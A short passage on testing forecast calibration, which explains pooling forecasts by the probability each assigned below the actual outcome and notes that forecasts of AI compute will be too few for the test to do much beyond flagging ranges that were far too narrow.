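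Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Even if ten independent 90 per cent ranges are well calibrated, there is about a one in four chance that two or more will miss. A forecaster can pool forecasts that look different lengths of time ahead by recording the probability each one assigned to values below the actual outcome. Over many well-calibrated forecasts, those probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* applies this test to thousands of hindcasts. Forecasts of AI compute will number in the dozens at best, and most will share the same few outcomes, so for years the test will mainly identify ranges that were far too narrow.
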